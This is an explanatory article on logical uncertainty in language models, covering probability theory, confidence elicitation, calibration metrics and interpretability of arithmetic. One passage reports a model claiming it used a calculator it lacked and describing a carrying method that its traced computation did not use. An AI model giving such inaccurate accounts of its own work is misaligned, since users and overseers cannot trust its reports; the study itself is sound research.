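# Logical Uncertainty in Language Models: Confidence About Computations They Have Not Completed

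## What is logical uncertainty, and when does a language model face it?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that follows from what one already knows and that more computation alone could settle. The usual example is a distant digit of pi. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the $10^{100}$th decimal digit, which nobody has the computing power to work out. The definition of pi fixes that digit, so it isn't random. Still, it is sensible to give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, and most people would bet that way, even though no one has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run.

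Such probabilities can differ from 50%. Yuan also considers whether some very large number $N$ is prime. Before trying any divisors, one can reasonably guess a probability of about $1/\ln N$, which is about 1 in 230 for a number of around a hundred digits. Noticing that $N$ is odd doubles the estimate to 1 in 115, because no even number that large is prime.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often face this situation. A user might ask what the product of two large numbers is, what a piece of code will print, or whether a conjecture is true. Logic or arithmetic already determines the answer, but the model may reply without having done the work needed to find it. Anyone using the reply would want to know how much to trust it.

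Logical uncertainty differs from uncertainty about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire, and an observer who knows its program. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and they have to look at the coin to find out. Or they may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which they could work out by thinking but haven't yet. A language model faces the first kind of uncertainty when asked for the birthday of someone its training text never mentioned, and the second when asked for a product it hasn't worked out. Many practical questions involve both. For example, a model debugging a program may not know which file the program will read, and may also not have traced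 what the program does with it.

### Why standard probability has no room for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the usual axioms of probability. They use a set $\Omega$ of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case, and each statement corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true. No probability is negative, $\Omega$ has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities.

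A theorem of arithmetic is true in every possibility that fits the axioms of arithmetic. For a reasoner who accepts those axioms, the set that represents the theorem is therefore the whole of $\Omega$, and the theorem has probability 1 even if the reasoner has never seen a proof.

The same result follows from implication. If $A$ implies $B$, every possibility in $A$ is also in $B$, so

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \ge P(A).$$

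Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then $1+1=2$ implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the claim gets probability 0. In neither case can a perfect Bayesian assign the claim a probability of one tenth. The argument assumes that the reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

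People put up with the assumption for so long partly because it does no harm in the problems where Bayesian methods started, such as judging a coin's bias from twenty tosses. Pettigrew (2020) points this out in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, and explains that the logical relations in those problems are plain to anyone who understands the set-up. The Dutch book argument, the best-known argument for the probability axioms, also supports the assumption. A Dutch book is a series of bets, each acceptable by the bettor's own probabilities, that together lose money for certain. Someone who gives probability one tenth to "the digit is 7" will pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. If the digit is actually 3, that bet is certain to lose money.

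Pettigrew's counterexample is a first-year logic student who fills in a four-row truth table to decide whether the formula $((p \to q) \to p) \to p$ is always true. It would be odd to call the student irrational for being unsure at the start, or for growing surer as each row comes out true. Pettigrew follows the philosopher Ian Hacking and judges bets only against the possibilities that the person has not yet ruled out, by observation or by reasoning. The ten-cent bet on the digit is then acceptable, since the bettor has not ruled out a 7. Logical omniscience remains a standard for ideal agents with no limits on computation or storage.

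Assigning probabilities to false statements also requires changing other parts of probability theory, though. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of a bettor who assigns probability one half to the googolth digit of pi being odd and one half to it being even (a googol is $10^{100}$). One of these possibilities contradicts arithmetic, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A bettor who follows every implication should therefore value the bet at half a billion dollars. Someone who is unsure of logical facts must have followed only some of the implications, and a theory has to describe how their probabilities should behave before they follow the rest. Logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices that no efficient betting strategy can exploit, is one such theory.

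### A multiplication, half checked

Suppose a model guesses, without showing any work, that 8,347 × 6,129 = 51,158,763, and that its guesses of this kind are right half the time. Then 0.5 is a reasonable starting probability that this guess is right.

We can quickly check the guess using remainders on division by 9. A number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 8,347 add up to 22, which leaves 4, and the digits of 6,129 add up to 18, which leaves 0. The product must therefore leave 4 × 0 = 0. The digits of the guess add up to 36, which also leaves 0, so the guess passes the check.

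A right answer always passes. If wrong answers fall evenly over the nine possible remainders, one wrong answer in nine passes too. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{9}} = 0.9.$$

In whole numbers: out of 180 such guesses, 90 are right and pass, 90 are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones pass, so 90 of the 100 that pass are right. The probability went from 0.5 to 0.9 and no new fact about the world came in. Everything the check used was already in the question and the guess. (The guess is in fact right, so a logically omniscient reasoner would have given it probability 1 throughout and learned nothing from the check.)

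Mathematicians do the same with formulas. In a comment under Yuan's post, David Corfield, who has written on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, describes someone who is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. When the height is zero, the formula should give the area of a flat ring, and it does. Corfield assigns a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, so the probability that the formula is right rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

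How much a passed check should raise confidence depends on how answers go wrong, and for multiplication "evenly over the remainders" is only a convenient assumption. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a manual inspection of two small models' multiplication mistakes, with error categories that include slipped carries and single wrong digits. A slipped carry shifts the answer by a power of ten, which always changes the remainder by 1, so the check catches it. A single wrong digit passes only if a 0 has replaced a 9 or a 9 has replaced a 0. With random digits that happens once in 45 times, and if all errors were like this, a pass would raise the probability to about 0.98 instead of 0.9. Swapping two digits of the answer leaves the digit sum unchanged, so the check always misses it. In this example the check also misses errors in reading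 the other factor, because 6,129 is a multiple of 9. A model that misread 8,347 as 8,341 and then multiplied correctly would still pass.

The 0.5 and the one in nine are facts about how a given model behaves, so the calculation isn't purely logical. A reasoner can only get these numbers from experience with that model or from good guesses about it.

### How a model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. Some models treat "147" as a single token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) notes that others, including Google's Gemma 2, process numbers one digit at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

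Language models are usually trained in two stages. In the first, the model learns only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that writes out long workings. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Base models can already do some arithmetic. The four tested in *Modular Arithmetic* got at least 98.5% of simple additions right.

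A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of circuits. A longer text gives each layer more earlier tokens to draw on, which makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The computation per token is therefore fixed in its number of sequential steps, but only roughly fixed in its total arithmetic. The model gets more depth by writing a token and feeding it back in as input for another pass.

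A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its final answer. It serves much the same purpose as the partial products a person writes down when multiplying on paper, which save them from having to hold them all in mind.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that extra steps really do buy something. Their subject is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and they count how many written steps it needs on inputs of length $n$. For any reasonable step limit $r(n)$ of at least $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

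$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide in about $r(n)$ steps. Raising the limit from $n$ to $n^{1.01}$ already brings new problems within reach. The proof builds on a known correspondence between transformers with a chain of thought and Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for which more time has long been known to mean more power. It is a result about idealised transformers and ever longer inputs, so it doesn't tell us how much a particular model gains from a particular extra paragraph.

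He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply out long lists of permutations of five objects, where each product depends on the one before. The models were right at every length tested when they wrote out the running product. When the experimenters erased this written chain before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. On MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 0.52 and 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filler tokens can't replace the chain on a task that needs many steps in sequence, because they carry no intermediate results forward.

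Circuits of fixed depth can in principle multiply numbers of any length, so no theorem of this kind rules out a model multiplying in one pass. In practice, models fail when the numbers are long enough. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, while even frontier models can't do five-digit ones. The example above multiplies two four-digit numbers, which is between these sizes and therefore a good place to look for partial doubt.

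Some models can take extra computation steps without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers looped transformers, which run their layers repeatedly before producing a token. The length of the text these models write is a poor guide to how much computation they do.

### Truth, correctness and success

When somebody reports that a model is "70% confident", the number can refer to any of three things:

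- the probability that a statement is true;
- the probability that an answer the model has already given is correct, or answer confidence;
- the probability that the model will solve a problem it has not yet attempted, or an advance forecast.

For the multiplication, "8,347 × 6,129 = 51,158,763" is true exactly when the answer is right. When the task is to prove a statement, the statement can be true even if the model fails to prove it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A model could reasonably be 95% sure that the conjecture is true, given how many cases mathematicians have checked, and only 2% sure of proving it, given how many mathematicians have failed.

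Suppose the model tries to prove the conjecture and fails. It expected to fail, so the probability that the conjecture is true barely changes, falling from 95% to 93/98, or 94.9%. Now suppose it produces something that looks like a proof. If such attempts yield a sound proof 2% of the time and a convincing but flawed one 8% of the time, the answer confidence should be 20%. The probability that the conjecture is true is still about 96%, because a flawed proof is little reason to doubt the conjecture. The only firm link between these probabilities is that a sound proof guarantees truth, so neither the advance forecast nor the answer confidence should exceed the probability that the conjecture is true.

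An advance forecast also depends on how many tokens the model may use, and is incomplete if it doesn't state that limit. The same model might have an even chance of getting a four-digit product right in one pass and a much better chance if it can write out the partial products. Models also usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. A 50% forecast of success can therefore be exactly right even when the correct answer is not in doubt.

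## How is a model's confidence elicited and scored?

Researchers have five main ways to get a confidence number from a language model. They can take the probabilities it computes for its tokens, ask it whether its own answer is true, ask it to write down a probability, sample many answers and count how often they agree, or train a small classifier on its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). These methods can give very different results for the same answer to the same question.

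### Five ways to get a number

A model computes token probabilities anyway, so they cost nothing extra, although some companies don't release them to users. For an answer of several tokens, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual formula, a product:

$$\text{confidence} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ is any reasoning the model has written, and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ are the tokens of the answer. If a model writes 51,158,763 as three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.8 and 0.7, its confidence comes to about 0.55.

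These are probabilities of writing a particular string, though. A model that splits its probability between "1/2" and "0.5" looks unsure even though it always gives the same answer. A chain of thought can instead make a model look too sure. The final answer often repeats a number from the last line of working, so its tokens get probabilities near 1 even if an earlier step is wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a long response doesn't fix this, since a thousand tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.00004.

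In the P(True) method, researchers use a second query to show the model the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True" as its confidence. This is closer to answer confidence as defined above, but the model checking the answer is the same one that may have made the mistake. *The Validation Gap* (2025) gave small models worked arithmetic problems in which the same wrong number appeared in both the working and the final answer, each paired with an error-free version. The best model, Phi-3-Mini, classified both versions correctly in only about 41% of pairs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's.

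Asking a model to state its confidence requires no access to its internals. The numbers tend to be high and round. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested three models from 2024 on questions about formal fallacies. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence of 100, while first-answer accuracy on this set and a companion set about causes was between 62% and 70%. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o offered even betting odds (a probability of one half) on 55% of its answers, yet it stated a confidence of 95 or more on 40% of them. When the models were asked to reconsider, the results also varied with the prompt. Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers when told only to think again carefully, but 98% when the researchers had first asked for a confidence score and then presented the double-check as routine.

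Newer reasoning models are also sensitive to how the request is worded. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six ways of asking. Some had the model report confidence along with its answer, and others scored the finished reasoning in a second pass. In mathematics, a plain request did about as well as any. Second-pass scores differed with the instructions even though the reasoning was identical, so the wording must have changed the scores.

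One variant combines stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin writing a decimal, "0.", and then looks at the probability $P(d)$ of each possible next digit:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If the model gives probability 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the result is 0.88. Sampling one digit would lose the information about how the model distributed probability across the digits.

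Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model uses such phrases consistently by its own standards. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average confidence that went with each phrase, then used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 when they applied the averages from one dataset to another. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same model may therefore mean different levels of confidence by "probably" in algebra and in history. The study measured underlying confidence by agreement between samples, so its results depend on how good that measure is.

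To measure sampling agreement, researchers ask the same question repeatedly and take the share of samples that give the most common answer. Asking ten times, for example, takes ten times the compute. The method also requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy for whole numbers and hard for paragraphs. The share applies to the question and, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes, doesn't score any particular chain of reasoning, even though one sample may contain a slip that the other nine avoided.

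A probe needs access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers to train on. Once trained, it takes little compute to run because it needs only one pass. Depending on its training labels, it can estimate whether a statement is true, whether an answer is correct or how likely the model is to succeed later. It may learn a shortcut, such as "long numbers usually mean a wrong answer", that fails on other kinds of question. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the choice between probes and sampling as a trade-off between labelled data and repeated computation. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they trained a classifier on features of 20 sampled answers. Adding the model's token probabilities and activations made the classifier only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

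### A model that repeats its mistakes

Sampling agreement measures repeatability. Suppose a model multiplies 8,347 by 6,129 ten times, drops the same carry each time, and gets 51,058,763. Its agreement is 10 out of 10, so its confidence is 1.0, but the answer is too small by 100,000. Ten more samples would repeat the mistake. The remainder check from the previous section would catch it, because the answer's digits add up to 35, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, and the correct remainder is 0.

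*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. To test for it, the model answers once by always choosing its most likely next token, then 15 more times with random sampling. The error counts as self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) credits Tan and colleagues with showing that detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on such errors. These errors have the highest possible agreement, so the detectors rank a correct answer level with them at best, and below them if any of its samples disagree.

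Reasoning seems to make this problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same model weights with reasoning mode on and off, over five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The practical effect was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also shrank the set of problems on which differences between samples could affect the outcome, by a factor of 2.7. Token probabilities were not a safe substitute, because in some cases a higher probability for the answer predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on.

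### Three scores

After eliciting a confidence for each answer, researchers compare it with whether the answer is correct. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$ out of $n$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

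$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

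$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose two models attempt the same ten multiplications and each gets six right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.6 every time. Model B gives 0.9 on its six correct answers and 0.7 on its four wrong ones.

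| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.202 |

Model A's answers all fall into one group, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. Model B's groups are off by 0.1 and 0.7, so its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.34$. It ranks all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.7^2 = 0.202$.

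ECE favours Model A and AUROC favours Model B. The Brier score slightly favours B, and it is possible to see why by splitting it in two. When every answer in a group has the same confidence,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

The left-hand sum penalizes miscalibration, and the right-hand sum penalizes putting right and wrong answers in the same group. Model A's 0.24 comes entirely from the right-hand sum, and Model B's 0.202 comes entirely from the left-hand sum. Two models with equal Brier scores could therefore have quite different faults.

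Which model is better depends on the use. Someone deciding which products to recalculate would want Model B, since rechecking every answer with confidence below 0.8 finds all four errors. Someone betting on each answer at the model's own odds would do better with Model A, because bets on Model B's wrong answers at 0.7 would lose money. If the pattern held on further problems, replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.7 with 0 would fix Model B's confidence. No such relabelling would help Model A, because its numbers don't indicate which answers are wrong.

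ECE can also be low just because the test set is easy. A model that always gives 100% confidence and is right on 97% of an easy set has an ECE of only 0.03, but if it gets 60% right on a harder set, its ECE there is 0.40. ECE also depends on the choice of groups. If 0.7 and 0.9 fell into one wide group, Model B's ECE would drop from 0.34 to 0.22 with no change in its behaviour.

Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different ability because they depend on accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time. This is a reason to control for accuracy, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proposes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites a finding by Tao and colleagues that, across models, calibration is nearly uncorrelated with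 ranking, or how well a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An evaluation should therefore report accuracy, a measure of calibration and a measure of ranking, and preferably include a plot of the confidences.

### Why computations make a clean test

Calculating any of the three scores requires knowing which answers are right. A computer can calculate a product exactly, but the right answer can be less clear on other tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of agreement as a confidence signal, found that a few questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that confidently gave the right answer to such a question would be scored as overconfident. Using another model to grade open-ended answers would add the grader's mistakes to the measurement.

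Researchers can also vary the difficulty of a computation gradually. As they add digits to a multiplication problem, a model goes from almost always right to almost always wrong, and its confidence should fall with its accuracy. Researchers can generate new problems at will, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

The product of two numbers doesn't depend on any hidden event, so a model's doubt about it can only come from work the model hasn't done or may have done badly. Answers are also easy to compare, since two whole numbers are either equal or not. This makes arithmetic a good place to study logical uncertainty, but the results may not carry over to proofs, where an argument can be partly right and experts may need weeks to find the flaw.

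### How the methods compare

The largest recent comparison, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), applied four methods to the same 685,000 long responses. The responses came from 12 open models answering arithmetic and science questions, from school to graduate level.

Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and was unrelated to accuracy in ordinary assistant models. It tracked accuracy somewhat better in reasoning models, most clearly in OpenAI's gpt-oss family. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. Multiplying token probabilities over the whole response gave values near zero. Of these measures, only agreement between ten samples was well calibrated.

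In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues looked at the probabilities models gave to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Many assistants put nearly all their probability on one letter, while the base models they came from were usually better calibrated. Reasoning models varied by developer, with the probabilities concentrated on one option in gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral but spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weighed several options in their written reasoning. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't check because the developers don't disclose the details.

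This is good evidence for sampling agreement, with some reservations. On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each option separately, so rejecting an obviously wrong option counted as a success. But the same conclusion held on the arithmetic sets, which required a free numerical answer. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that shared errors were a systematic problem on their questions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports less favourable results. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of the distinct cases were confidently wrong for everyone who ran the experiment, and 50% for at least one person. Some of this may reflect a preference for certain answer letters, which Müller and colleagues designed their set-up to avoid. The two results are also compatible in principle. If unanimous answers are right 95% of the time over a whole test, agreement is well calibrated on average, but the errors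 in the other 5% can't be identified from agreement.

The ranking of methods can reverse on tasks with one-word answers. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) had models flag unsafe or fabricated text and found token probabilities more useful than stated confidence. When the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, stated confidence caught 15.5% of the text that should have been flagged with reasoning on and 10% with it off. In these tasks the classification token is itself the judgement, so its probability is less likely to reflect the model merely copying out a conclusion.

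Combining signals has so far helped little. Althoubi weighted each sampled answer by a measure of confidence before counting votes. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, none beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

### Is there a belief behind the number?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether any of these numbers measures a credence (a degree of belief). They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally, rather than as shorthand for a useful number. Many of these researchers say they want honest models, and a model could be well calibrated without being honest, just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

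Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. A credence here is an internal state that helps cause behaviour, as a person's degree of belief does. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, so the activations contain relevant information. But that information could belong to some other kind of state, and a signal that separates true from false need not come in degrees.

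Their sceptical argument is that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if models have them. A stated number is one draw from a random process, so a single report could easily be off. Taking many reports reduces that problem but introduces another, because the spread of the samples depends on settings chosen by the user. One of these is temperature, $T$, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If $x_k$ is the model's raw score for token $k$, its probability is

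$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

Suppose that a model, asked whether a digit of pi is odd or even, answers "odd" with probability 0.7 and "even" with probability 0.3 at sampling temperature $T = 1$. The same model answers "odd" 84% of the time at $T = 0.5$ and only 60% of the time at $T = 2$. Other sampling settings discard unlikely tokens altogether, which can make every sampled answer the same.

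Sampling at temperature 1 and discarding nothing removes the distortion, because it uses the probabilities that training shaped. Keeling and Street accept this, but they still see no explanation of why the share of samples that give an answer should match the model's credence in it. The case for these settings is also weaker for assistants than for base models, because post-training changes the probabilities for reasons other than predicting text. The choice of temperature also affects results. *Too Consistent to Detect* sampled at 0.5, so some errors it counted as unanimous might not have been unanimous at 1.

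Output probabilities raise a different difficulty because they apply to tokens, whereas credences apply to propositions. Suppose a model is asked whether 8,347 × 6,129 = 51,158,763 and gives probability 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to other ways of saying yes, 0.20 to ways of saying no, 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. Its credence could be 0.50 if only "Yes" counts, 0.60 if all the affirmative words count, or 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 if the irrelevant words and "Probably" are excluded from the total. None of these rules handles "Probably" well, because the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of its own. Rewording the question would change all these numbers.

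One could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street say this would need its own justification. *Are language models rational?* (2024) presents a more hopeful view of starting from next-token probabilities, because they come from the model's internals. But it acknowledges that they are only about the next token, so something further must connect them to strength of belief.

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a product can ignore much of this, because a reliable confidence number is useful even if it doesn't reflect a belief. But a good score isn't enough to show what the model believes, since Model A could have earned its perfect ECE by writing "0.6" every time without reading the questions.

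## How well do models judge results they have not worked out?

How far to trust a model's immediate answer depends partly on how much computation the model can do before it writes anything. It can work out small sums completely before writing. In 2025, interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained model compute, traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, and followed how each feature strengthens or weakens others as the model computes the next token.

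### Adding without carrying

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5", much like a memorised table of one-digit additions. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

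The rough path doesn't have to be very precise. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so placing the sum between 88 and 97, for example, is enough to identify it as 95. A worse estimate would give an answer that has the right last digit but is off by ten. If the rough path were split between two ranges, the model might divide its token probabilities between 85 and 95. The model could therefore be partly unsure of a sum within a single pass, although the researchers didn't test for this.

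When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the traced features showed the two paths instead. Their explanation is that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately. A model also learns to write statements of confidence, so these may not draw on whatever produced the answer.

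The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic questions. In one journal citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36, which can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the answer.

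In another test, the same model was given a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation behind the number it gave. Their method misses some of what a model computes, so they couldn't rule one out. They also chose to present cases where the method had worked, and the account of 36 + 59 may not apply to longer numbers or other models.

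### How much fits before the first word

As mentioned in the first section, most models can multiply three-digit numbers without written reasoning, but even frontier models fail with five-digit numbers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) gives comparable figures for word problems and exam questions. Three open models answered the same questions both with room to reason and with a limit of 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH.

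| Accuracy without → with written reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% → 73.6% | 23.1% → 91.1% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.7% → 63.3% | 16.8% → 84.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68.8% → 71.3% | 74.1% → 78.7% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.2% → 85.5% | 90.5% → 90.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |

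GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps and have no answer options to guess from, so the 39.9% accuracy reflects a good deal of unwritten calculation. Within the benchmarks, accuracy without reasoning fell steadily as problems needed more steps, but accuracy with reasoning hardly changed. Because a model that answers such problems immediately is often right and often wrong, a confidence number is useful to the user.

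These are small models from 2024, and 32 tokens leave room for a little working, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a model can compute in a single pass. The high ARC scores may partly reflect questions that were in the training data. A theorem about the limits of a single pass inspired the study, but for these models it applies only to prompts of more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, so the results rest on the measurements alone.

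He and colleagues locate the limit more precisely for the permutation task from the first section. Without a written chain, their small transformers succeeded only on lists up to a certain length, and those with more layers handled longer lists. For the 60 even permutations of five objects, they say that no fixed number of passes can do better on very long lists than blind guessing, which is right 1 time in 60.

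This also limits what confidence can do. Suppose a model could pick out one list in ten on which its immediate answer was right 90% of the time. Keeping those answers and guessing on the rest would give an accuracy of

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{60} = 0.105,$$

which is well above 1 in 60. So no such selection is possible, and the only calibrated confidence is about 1/60 on every list. Ordinary arithmetic is more forgiving. A model can tell that 2,000 × 3,000 is easier than 8,347 × 6,129, and it can give different confidences to the two.

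### CalibratedMath: teaching GPT-3 to say how sure it is

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested whether a model could learn to put such differences into words. They used GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task. The tasks have sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and the way the numbers are written.

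Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after each answer. They first had it answer 100 questions from each training sub-task with no working, and used the share it got right as the confidence label for every answer in that sub-task. The training questions covered only addition, subtraction and a few related tasks such as rounding. They then tested GPT-3 on two other sets, Multiply-divide (multiplication, division, remainders and percentages) and Multi-answer (questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208). GPT-3's answers stayed the same throughout, so training could improve only the confidence.

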